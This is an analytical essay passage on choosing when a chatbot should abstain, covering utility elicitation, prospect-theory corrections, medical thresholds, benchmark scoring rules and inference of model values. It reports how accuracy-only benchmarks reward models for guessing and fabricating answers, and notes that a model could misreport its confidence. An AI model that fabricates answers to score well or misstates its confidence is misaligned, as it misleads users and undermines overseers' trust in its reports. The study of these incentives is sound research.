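They asked students and medical residents to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and choosing between two operations. The common operation gave 5 more years of life with disease 1 and 6 with disease 2. The new operation gave only 2 years with disease 1 but more years with disease 2, and each person wrote down how many years with disease 2 would make the operations equally good. They then repeated the question, each time replacing the 6 years with the person's previous answer. The average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Together with the starting 6 years, these lifespans should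 be equally spaced in utility, so on a scale from 0 at 6 years to 1 at 31.5 years, the three in between should have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

Twenty of these people then answered standard gamble questions, choosing between one of their middle lifespans for certain and a gamble between their longest and shortest. A second experiment asked 35 people similar questions about money.

| Utility from the trade-off method | Standard gamble, life years | Standard gamble, money | λ from the trade-off method | λ from the standard gamble, life years |
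| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.563 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 3 | 7 |

(The λ columns treat the sure lifespan as if it were abstaining.)

For life years, the standard gamble more than doubled the error penalty in every row. Fourteen of the 20 people gave a higher probability than predicted all three times, and nobody gave a lower or equal one all three times. Certainty equivalents were closer to the trade-off results, differing significantly from them for life years but not for money.

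The trade-off questions always came first and the standard gambles last, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the gap. I doubt they explain most of it, because earlier studies also found that standard gambles make people look very risk-averse.

One of several possible causes is the certainty effect, people's tendency to overvalue certain outcomes. Maurice Allais described the best-known example in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The first pair is the second pair with an 89% chance of $1 million added to each side, so anyone who makes both choices violates the independence axiom. In a standard gamble about the chatbot, abstaining is always the certain option, which may make it look better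 than it is.

McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, suggested comparing gambles with other gambles to avoid this. We could ask the team member to choose between two gambles. The first gives a 50% chance of no answer and a 50% chance of a wrong one. The second gives a chance *q* of a right answer, and otherwise a wrong one. If she is indifferent when *q* is 0.36, then no answer has a utility of 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. Someone who gives 0.84 in the standard gamble and 0.72 here is probably giving extra weight to certainty. The method still relies on her judging the probabilities 0.5 and 0.36 correctly.

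Distorted probabilities can't be the whole explanation, though. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked people for a certainty equivalent and later asked the reverse question. Suppose someone says that $40 is as good as a 50% chance of $100. If she is later asked what chance of $100 is as good as $40, she should say 50%, even if she treats 50% as though it were 40%, because the same distortion applies both times. Hershey and Schoemaker ran four experiments, covering gains and losses and both question orders, and found serious inconsistencies in all of them.

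They thought people's reference points had shifted. When the $40 is fixed, people think of it as already theirs, so the gamble looks like a chance to gain $60 or lose $40. Most people weigh losses more heavily than gains, so they demand better odds. Random error, anchoring and regret could each produce some bias, but none could explain the pattern alone. The same shift seems likely to affect the chatbot team, since silence is the fixed option and it is easy to see a wrong answer as a loss compared with saying nothing.

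Overvaluing certainty, underweighting high probabilities and treating errors as losses would all raise the indifference probability the team states. So a team that uses its standard-gamble result without correcting for these effects will probably build a chatbot that abstains too often.

### Correcting for distorted probabilities

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, offers a way to correct the figure. In this theory, people give a probability *p* a weight *w*(*p*), which may differ from *p*. A common formula is

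*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated γ at 0.61 for monetary gains.

Suppose a team member is indifferent at 0.90. If she weighs probabilities this way, the gamble was worth *w*(0.90) to her, not 0.90, so the utility of abstaining is *w*(0.90). With γ = 0.61:

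- 0.90^0.61 = 0.938
- 0.10^0.61 = 0.245
- (0.938 + 0.245)^(1/0.61) = 1.318
- *w*(0.90) = 0.938 / 1.318 ≈ 0.71

The error penalty is then 0.71/0.29, or about 2.5. Without the correction it would be 9. In the bisection example, the correction lowers the range from 0.8125–0.875 to about 0.62–0.68, and λ drops from between 4.3 and 7 to between 1.6 and 2.1.

Loss aversion calls for a further correction. If the member treats abstaining as her reference point and weighs losses *k* times as heavily as gains, her stated λ is *k* times too large. Brown, Imai and colleagues averaged 607 estimates of *k* from 150 articles and got 1.955. Here is what a stated 0.90 could mean under various assumptions:

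| Assumption | Utility of abstaining | λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distortion | 0.90 | 9 |
| γ = 0.61 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| γ = 0.92 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| γ = 1.2 | 0.92 | 12.2 |
| *k* = 1.955, no weighting | 0.82 | 4.6 |
| *k* = 2, with γ = 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses | 0.77 | 3.3 |

One objection to the correction is that it uses an average from other people. The last row uses the medians that Lipman and colleagues found among their students. Their median γ for gains was 0.92, which gives a much smaller correction than 0.61. For gains, 42% of the students had a γ above 1. Some of those estimates are probably noise, but for anyone whose true γ is above 1, correcting with 0.61 moves the figure in the wrong direction.

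Averages across studies aren't much safer, even when they draw on plenty of data. In *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) analyzed 812 estimates from 166 papers and found vast differences between studies. The best predictors of a study's result were features of the experiment and the way it measured preferences. A γ estimated from certainty equivalents for money may therefore not apply to standard gambles about chatbots.

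Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, accept that the size of the correction is speculative, but still recommend corrected utilities over uncorrected ones when it isn't possible to resolve people's inconsistencies with them in person. This seems reasonable to me, because using the uncorrected figure also assumes the same values for everyone, γ = 1 and *k* = 1. In their experiment, the correction also removed the discrepancy between standard gambles and certainty equivalents.

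Later evidence is less encouraging for averages. Lipman and colleagues compared students' answers to standard gambles and to time trade-offs, which ask how many years of life someone would give up to be in full health. For the mildest condition, the standard gamble gave a value of 0.75 and the time trade-off gave 0.665. When the researchers measured each student's weights and loss aversion directly, the corrected values for that condition were 0.506 and 0.492, and the two methods no longer differed significantly for any condition. When they fitted the standard formula to each student instead, gaps of about 0.1 remained. So even a γ fitted to each student didn't work well, and one borrowed from other people would presumably do worse.

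Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that the corrected value is right. The corrected value of 0.492 is far below the 0.876 that the Dutch health system's national valuation gives the same condition. Lipman and colleagues attribute part of this gap to their sample of young, healthy students, but the correction widened the gap.

For a product team of five people, discussing the answer with the member is better than borrowing a γ. The interviewer can tell her that her 0.90 might reflect a dislike of uncertainty more than a judgement about harm, and show her that the chatbot would leave these 300 questions unanswered at 0.90, but answer them and get 60 wrong at 0.71. If she still prefers 0.90, I would use it. In a survey of 2,000 users, nobody can have that conversation, so it makes more sense to apply the correction and report how the result changes with γ.

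### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors have used this kind of threshold since the 1970s. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, asked in 1975 how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Let *B* be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, compared with not treating them, and let *C* be the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the probability of disease is *p*, treatment is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, so the threshold is

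*p* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

This is the indifference probability again, with treating in place of answering and λ = *C*/*B*. If treatment does nine times as much good to the sick as harm to the healthy, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%. Antibiotics for suspected bacterial meningitis are a similar case, since waiting can be fatal and an unnecessary course usually does little harm.

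*B* and *C* are both differences between treating and not treating, so the formula works even though not treating is terrible for the sick and fine for the healthy. Similarly, the chatbot's threshold didn't require silence to have a single value.

Doctors can estimate parts of *B* and *C* from clinical trials, such as how many strokes a drug prevents and how many serious bleeds it causes. Someone still has to judge how many bleeds are as bad as a stroke, but that is an easier question than "how sure do you need to be?" The chatbot team could do the same with its error logs, and compare the resulting threshold with its members' standard gambles. (Where doctors can't agree on *B* and *C*, they sometimes compare decision rules over a whole range of thresholds.)

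In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer added the option of running a test first, which produces two thresholds. Suppose *B* = 1 and *C* = 4, and the chatbot can look up the answer in a perfectly reliable database, with the delay counting as a loss of 0.1. Without the database, it should answer when its confidence is above 80%. With the database, looking up the answer is better than staying silent when *p* × 1 is greater than 0.1, so above 10% confidence. Answering immediately is better than looking it up only when (1 − *p*) × 4 is less than 0.1, so above 97.5%. Between 10% and 97.5%, the chatbot should use the database. Once a quick check like this is available, the 80% threshold no longer matters, so the team should find out what checks the chatbot can make before running standard gambles.

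### When team members disagree

Suppose five members of the team have given these figures:

| Member | Indifference probability | λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 0.75 | 3 |
| Chloe | 0.80 | 4 |
| Dev | 0.90 | 9 |
| Ema | 0.98 | 49 |

The average indifference probability is about 0.81, which corresponds to a λ of about 4.2. But the average λ is 13.3, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.93. A chatbot that is 85% confident should answer if the threshold is 0.81 but abstain if it is 0.93.

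The two averages differ because they put the members' utilities on different common scales. Averaging the indifference probabilities assumes that going from a wrong answer to a right one matters equally to everyone. Averaging λ assumes that going from no answer to a right one matters equally to everyone, which makes Ema's dread of errors count for more than everyone else's combined. We can't determine which scale is fair from standard gambles, because they only compare outcomes for the same person.

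The median, 0.80, avoids the problem. It is also the threshold the team would reach by voting on each level of confidence. At 85%, for example, Ana, Ben and Chloe would outvote Dev and Ema and choose to answer. The median is hard to manipulate. If Ema said 0.99 instead of 0.98, the average λ would jump from 13.3 to 23.3, but the median wouldn't move. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly Ema feels, even though she may be the only person on the team who has worked in a hospital.

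So before combining the numbers, the team should find out why they differ. If Ema knows of an interaction the others don't, the disagreement is about facts, and the team can settle it by correcting the description of a wrong answer and running the gambles again. If they all expect the same harms and Ema still says 0.98, they disagree about values.

In that case the team may not need a single number. Users are the ones who will get the headache or the hospital stay, and they will disagree at least as much as the team does. A chatbot can apply a different threshold for each user, so the team could let users choose a more or less cautious setting and use the median only for those who don't choose.

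## What developers' scoring rules and choices imply

A chatbot team can run standard gambles on its own members, but outsiders can rarely interview a developer this way. Outsiders can instead infer a developer's preferences from how it scores its models and which of two models it chooses. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences" and those people report when asked "stated preferences".

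Scoring rules are the easiest choices to read. If a rule gives points for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer, those points can go straight into the formula for the indifference probability:

| Scoring rule | Right | No answer | Wrong | Indifference probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One point off for an error | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
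| Four points off for an error | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0.8 |

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. For example, a quarter of a point for "I don't know" is equivalent to an error penalty, λ, of 1/3.

The zero in the first row describes the scoring rule, since a developer that reports accuracy may never have thought about abstention. The zero also describes the developer only if the developer uses the score to decide how to train its models or which ones to release.

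### Why accuracy-only tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, argues that developers do use it this way and that this helps explain why language models still make things up.

According to the paper, a model's initial training on a large body of text is bound to leave it with errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in these cases. But developers judge their models by benchmarks, and on an accuracy-only benchmark "I don't know" always scores 0, while a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring 1. Over 10,000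 such questions, a model that guesses gets about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, but it still ranks above a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

The paper proves that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. This is because abstaining always scores zero, while at least one answer has some chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score.

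The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks, in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, to find out how common such grading is. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing made-up facts. If so, its indifference probability is below 0, and a model would score higher by answering even when it is certain to be wrong.

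The paper argues that adding one good test of hallucination to such a collection doesn't help much, and some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten tests, of which nine count only accuracy and one deducts a point for each error. The average penalty is then 0.1 points per error, so a model that behaves the same way on all ten tests gets its best average by answering whenever its confidence is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. To raise this threshold to 50%, the tenth test would have to deduct ten points for each error.

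### Stating the penalty

The paper therefore proposes changing the main benchmarks themselves, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. Each question would include the instruction described earlier, which states the threshold, *t*, and the penalty. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, already deduct marks for wrong answers and tell candidates so, as the American SAT once did.

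Earlier hallucination tests often penalised errors without stating the penalty in the instructions. A model then has to use one level of caution whatever the penalty is, and its rank depends on that undisclosed penalty. If the instructions state the penalty, the same model can give an answer it is 40% confident in when *t* is 0.25 and withhold it when *t* is 0.75, so one model could rank first at every threshold. The proposal depends on models adjusting in this way, which researchers can only establish by experiment, for example by comparing a model's error rates across thresholds.

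Ideally, the penalty would match the real-world harm of errors. The paper calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, and it allows thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random". Such thresholds are a sensible way to compare models, but a benchmark with *t* = 0.75 then doesn't show how its designer values abstaining. Whoever deploys the model still has to choose a threshold.

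### Objections

The argument is weakest in its step from test scores to model behavior. OpenAI concedes in a companion post, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but says they motivate developers to build models that guess. The paper supports this with a proof about test-taking and a survey of benchmarks. These establish that an incentive exists, but measuring its strength would take an experiment in which developers changed the scoring and then counted the errors.

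OpenAI argues that better models will not eliminate the problem, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so accuracy will never reach 100%. Letting models search the web will not eliminate it either, because accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

A more serious objection is that wrong attempts are sometimes useful. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, agrees that unpenalised errors encourage models to attempt everything, but notes that an attempt at writing new code can be worthwhile even if it might not work. A programmer who runs a broken patch against a set of tests finds out within minutes that it fails, and may learn something from it. This is a good reason for a low penalty on some benchmarks, perhaps including SWE-bench. It is compatible with stating the penalty, because *t* can be 0.1 for code and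 0.9 for drug interactions.

The paper also concedes that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, because they leave out hedged answers, clarifying questions and the difference between small and large errors. It argues that three categories are still better than two. This is true, although the ibuprofen example showed how much the severity of errors can matter.

### A bound from two models

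OpenAI's own behaviour is some evidence that developers don't simply maximise accuracy. Its post compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate. But the post uses the comparison to illustrate the cost of guessing, and says that errors are worse than abstentions, so OpenAI evidently prefers the first record. To find what this implies, we can score each model per 100 questions, with an error penalty of λ:

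gpt-5-thinking-mini: 22 − 26λ

o4-mini: 24 − 75λ

gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher when 49λ is greater than 2, so when λ is above about 0.04, which corresponds to an indifference probability of about 0.04. A developer that would answer at 5% confidence and one that would require 99% should therefore both prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The preference hardly narrows down OpenAI's values, though it does rule out λ = 0, which accuracy-only grading implies.

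The bound is weak because the newer model gives up only 2 right answers to avoid 49 wrong ones, a trade that almost anyone would accept. A developer reveals more by turning down a trade, or by accepting one that gives up many right answers for each wrong one avoided.

An upper bound requires the opposite choice, in which a developer accepts more errors to get more right answers. Suppose OpenAI would rather release gpt-5-thinking-mini than a model that left every SimpleQA question blank. The all-blank model scores 0, so 22 − 26λ must be positive, which puts λ below 0.85 and the indifference probability below 0.46. This bound is tighter, but OpenAI never published such a choice. It might also be willing to release a model that does badly on SimpleQA if users mostly ask easier questions.

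Several choices together can set both a lower and an upper limit on a developer's λ. The perfectly calibrated system described at the start had 500 questions at 95% confidence, 300 at 70% and 200 at 40%. A developer that sets the cutoff at 80% gives up 210 right answers in the middle group to avoid 90 wrong ones, so its λ must be at least 210/90, or about 2.3. It also accepts 25 wrong answers in the top group to get 475 right ones, so its λ is at most 19. Its indifference probability is therefore between 0.7 and 0.95. If the questions were spread evenly over every level of confidence, the cutoff would equal the indifference probability. A choice between two finished models shows only whether the developer's λ is above or below the break-even penalty.

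Even a bound assumes that the developer chose the model for its record on factual questions. A company may instead release a model because it is cheaper to run or better at programming, or because the company had no way to build the alternative. The SimpleQA comparison partly avoids these problems because OpenAI commented on the records themselves, but that makes it closer to a stated preference than a revealed one.

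### Error costs hidden in metrics

People often compare models by accuracy so that they don't have to estimate the cost of an error. In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022) call this simplicity an illusion, because choosing accuracy amounts to setting that cost to zero. They consider zero probably one of the worst choices possible.

They have in mind companies that act on a model's prediction only when its confidence is high enough, and otherwise pass the case to a person. A company might think it can pick the most accurate model and set a threshold afterwards. Here is why that can fail. Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 customer requests, and the company acts on the 75 predictions in which each is most confident:

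| | Right, acted on | Wrong, acted on | Value at λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 74 | 1 | 70 |
| Model Y | 60 | 15 | 0 |

Model X makes nearly all of its errors when its confidence is low, so the threshold filters them out. Model Y's confidence doesn't indicate whether it is right. The two models have the same accuracy, but X is worth 70 right answers and Y is worth no more than having no model. Sayin and colleagues set the value of rejecting every prediction at 0 so that a negative score identifies a model that does more harm than good.

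More recent benchmarks do include a penalty for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that rewards models for abstaining when they don't know the answer. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The penalty is therefore 1, and the indifference probability is 0.5. The same penalty applies to questions about health, law, business and software, although errors in those fields do very different amounts of harm.

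The ranking depends on this penalty for wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, though its accuracy isn't among the top three. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 11%, its "hallucination rate". That rate and the net score together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

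Claude Fable 5.1 leads Gemini by about 9 points when the penalty (λ) is 0 and trails it by 8 when the penalty is 1. The two models tie when λ is about 0.54, which corresponds to an indifference probability of 0.35. Because the published figures are rounded, the true λ at which they tie could be from about 0.45 to 0.65. On this test, a buyer who would rather have an answer with a 30% chance of being correct than no answer should prefer Claude, and one who would turn down an answer with a 40% chance should probably prefer Gemini.

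A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This metric has the opposite flaw from accuracy, because it discourages answering. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and leaves 30 blank. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 25%. If it then answers one of the blank questions correctly, the rate rises to 10 out of 39, or 25.6%. If it answers that question wrongly instead, the rate rises to 11 out of 40, or 27.5%. Answering never lowers the rate, however confident the model is, so a developer that cared only about this metric would build a model that never answers.

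Combining the two metrics doesn't produce a stable penalty either. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists the weights in version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy on Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. If the index simply adds the two with those weights, the cost of one more wrong answer depends on how the model has done on the other questions:

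| Model's record | Implied λ | Implied indifference probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% right, 20% wrong | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 59% right, 5% wrong (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| 68% right, 22% wrong (Claude Fable 5.1) | none | none |

In the last row, replacing a blank with a right answer would slightly lower the combined score, because the rise in the hallucination rate outweighs the gain in accuracy. Presumably nobody intended this. The net score, with its single penalty of 1, is much easier to interpret.

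### Effects on users

All of these scoring rules treat each question separately and assume that the value of an answer depends only on whether it is right. But a chatbot's users can ignore a right answer or believe a wrong one, and the chatbot's earlier behavior may influence whether they believe it. A developer that cares about its users should include these effects when it decides how much abstaining is worth.

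Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people take an AI system's advice more readily if it sometimes gives none. The 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. They picked an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. For one group, the AI showed the message "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The other group got advice every time. In both groups, the AI recommended a good option that differed from the participant's choice on the last two decisions.

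| | Took the advice, AI always advised | Took the advice, AI sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who considered themselves financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two kinds of user was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts wasn't significant by itself. Self-described experts made up about a quarter of the sample, so the two changes roughly cancelled out in the average. A developer that measured only the average would conclude that abstaining had no effect on users.

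Among the experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in taking advice when their first choice was wrong. In the always-advised group, the share who took the advice in these cases fell from 57% to 41%. In the group whose AI sometimes abstained, it rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. The experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

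A rough calculation shows how much this could change a threshold. Suppose good advice is worth 1 if the user takes it and 0 if not, and the effect lasts only for the two decisions that the experiment measured. Two abstentions then lead an expert to accept 0.3 more pieces of good advice, or 0.15 per abstention. With an error penalty of 1, this raises the indifference probability from 0.5 to about 0.58. For everyone else, it would fall to about 0.47 if the drop in acceptance is real.

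These figures assume that the later advice is good, as it always was in the experiment. If later advice is sometimes wrong, greater acceptance of it is worth less. With an error penalty of 4 and advice that is right 80% of the time, greater acceptance is worth nothing, because the harm from wrong advice cancels the benefit of right advice. The AI in the experiment also abstained at random, so it withheld good advice, whereas a chatbot that abstains when unsure would mostly withhold its worst advice.

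People may also be far too ready to accept wrong advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that an AI model almost always got wrong, and let some participants consult that model.

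In one experiment, people without the AI gave no answer to 44% of the questions, compared with 3% among those who could consult it. The researchers had recorded three wrong AI replies to each question in advance and showed one at random, so the AI's mistakes were the same kind for everyone.

Other experiments added money. Participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, which is an error penalty of 1. In the third study, the researchers reminded participants of these stakes before every question. Assuming that every answer was either right or wrong, the results were:

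| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People were more careful when money was at stake, but they still declined far less often with the AI than without it. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. In the one study that measured confidence, when no money was at stake, people without the AI averaged 30 out of 100 and those with it averaged 76.

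The fall in right answers matters as much to a developer as the fall in "I don't know" answers. Access to the AI cut the share of questions people answered correctly from 28% to 11%, so a chatbot's wrong answer can replace a right one that the user would have reached alone. A scoring rule that gives 0 for abstaining omits this effect because it doesn't measure what the user does after the chatbot abstains.

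The size of the effect probably depends on how reliable the AI is. Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the AI give wrong answers, so that following it couldn't be a sensible way to get right answers. If an AI is right 95% of the time, people who stop saying "I don't know" and follow it are mostly better off. The researchers didn't test that case, or questions where an error would do real harm.

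They also didn't test an AI that abstains. They suggest that people who rely on a system that always answers may stop admitting ignorance, but they don't show that people would start again if the system said "I don't know". A group whose AI abstains on the questions it would get wrong would test this directly. If participants in that group declined to answer about as often as people with no AI, a developer could count the errors they avoided as a benefit of the AI's abstaining.

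## Separating what a system believes from what it values

Outsiders can read a value for abstaining directly from a developer's scoring rule, but not from a model's choices, because whether a model answers also depends on its confidence. A model that answers nearly everything may place little weight on errors, or it may overestimate how often it is right.

### Two models with the same record

Suppose two models answer exactly the same questions, those they have at least a 60% chance of getting right. Model A is calibrated and has an indifference probability of 0.6. Model B is overconfident. When its real chance of being right is 60%, its confidence is 80%, and its indifference probability is also 0.8. Here is how they would handle the 1,000 questions from the earlier coverage example:

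| Real chance of being right | Questions | A's confidence | B's confidence | What both models do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 500 | 95% | 98% | Answer |
| 70% | 300 | 70% | 86% | Answer |
| 40% | 200 | 40% | 64% | Abstain |

No record of answers and abstentions, however long, can distinguish Model A from Model B. A system with confidence *p* and error penalty λ answers when its odds of being right, *p*/(1 − *p*), are greater than λ. Model B's odds are 8/3 times too high, but its error penalty is also 8/3 times Model A's (4 versus 1.5), so the two differences cancel on every question. A model whose odds are ten times too high and whose λ is 15 would leave the same record, with an indifference probability of 0.94.

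The difference matters when a developer changes the models. If the developer corrects Model B's overconfidence, Model B will stop answering the 300 questions in the middle row, and its coverage will drop from 80% to 50%. The same correction has no effect on Model A.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) makes the same point about inferring a language model's losses, since different combinations of losses and probabilities can explain the same choice. Noisy choices don't help much. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) examines a statistical model of noisy choices in which a change in beliefs only approximately offsets a change in utilities. Even so, realistic amounts of data can determine the expected utilities precisely while revealing little about the underlying beliefs and utilities.

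### Possible remedies

A researcher can supply the probability by telling the model that a proposed answer has a 70% chance of being right and asking whether to give it. This works if the model accepts the figure, but a model that recognises the question may use its own estimate instead. People also distort even the probabilities they accept.

Another remedy is to measure the model's confidence separately, which assumes that the model acts on the confidence the researcher measures. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a test of that assumption. If a question affects the model's choice only through the model's confidence, then among questions with equal confidence, its best answer should be right equally often whether it answers or abstains. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on 200 questions, answers half of them and abstains on the rest. If its best answer is right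 for 85 of the 100 questions it answers and only 55 of the others, its choices reflect information that the reported 70% leaves out. The paper proves that no utility function can then reconcile the reported beliefs with the choices, even if the choices are partly random.

A model can pass this test and still misreport its confidence. Suppose Model B reports 60% whenever it acts on a confidence of 80%. It still acts on the same confidence whenever it gives the same report, so Model B passes the test and the researcher mistakes it for Model A.

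The researcher can also vary the stakes. At a stated threshold of 0.8, Model A would answer when its real chance of being right is at least 80%, and Model B when its chance is at least 60%. This difference reveals B's overconfidence, as long as both models use the stated penalty instead of their own. A calibrated Model C that treats every error as only three eighths as bad as the instructions imply would match Model B at every stated penalty. If the instructions deduct 4 points for an error, Model C would act as if they deducted 1.5 and answer when its chance of being right is at least 60%. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tries to remove this kind of ambiguity by training models to act on utilities that the researchers supply, without changing the models' beliefs.

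A statistical alternative is to estimate values and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for choices over repeated rounds with a partner. It assumes a form for the model's utilities and a list of possible mistakes, such as random lapses, repeating the last move out of habit and planning only one step ahead. It then finds which combinations of utilities and mistakes make the observed choices likely. The estimates reflect uncertainty about the listed mistakes, but not the possibility that the list is missing some.

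### Why more observation doesn't help

There is a general reason why every remedy needs an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to work out what people want from what they do. They modelled a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. In these terms, Model B's overconfidence is part of its planner.

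They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is short: for any behaviour, there is a planner that produces it whatever the rewards are. Collecting more data is no use, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Here are four explanations of Model A's record:

| What the model values | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
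| Right answers, with an error penalty of 1.5 | Maximises expected utility |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule of answering at 60% or above |
| Doing whatever it in fact does | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Not doing whatever it in fact does | Picks the action with the lowest reward |

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the explanations in the last three rows. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last three add almost nothing to that description, so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing both the rewards and the planner in any explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

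A realistic account of a human is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments for this claim about length and call it a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, though they argue that reasonable languages would give the same result.

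They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't provide them. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Few people would object to assuming that a chatbot trained to answer questions values right answers above wrong ones, and this assumption rules out the strangest explanations. It doesn't distinguish Model A from Model B, because both prefer right answers and maximise expected utility given their confidence. Distinguishing them requires a specific assumption about calibration, which is risky because language models are often overconfident.

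### How uncertain decisions reveal preferences

Preferences can be surprisingly easy to infer under stronger assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers an emergency room doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If every case were obvious, all competent doctors would make the same decisions, however bad they thought it was to miss a heart attack or to treat someone who wasn't having one. In doubtful cases, a doctor who worries more about missing a heart attack will treat patients whom another doctor would send home.

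Let *c* be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat one who is. The best rule is to treat when the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*, so *c* is the treatment threshold described earlier. An observer who knows each patient's probability can sort the patients by it and look for the point where the doctor starts treating.

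Laidlaw and Russell prove how many decisions the observer needs. To find *c* to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing it, this many are enough:

ln(2/δ) / (*d* × ε)

Here *d* is the density of cases near the threshold, which is 1 if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When *d* is 1, finding *c* to within 0.02 with 95% reliability takes ln(40)/0.02, or about 185 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 1,850. If there are no uncertain cases, *d* is 0 and no number of decisions is enough. The two researchers prove that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

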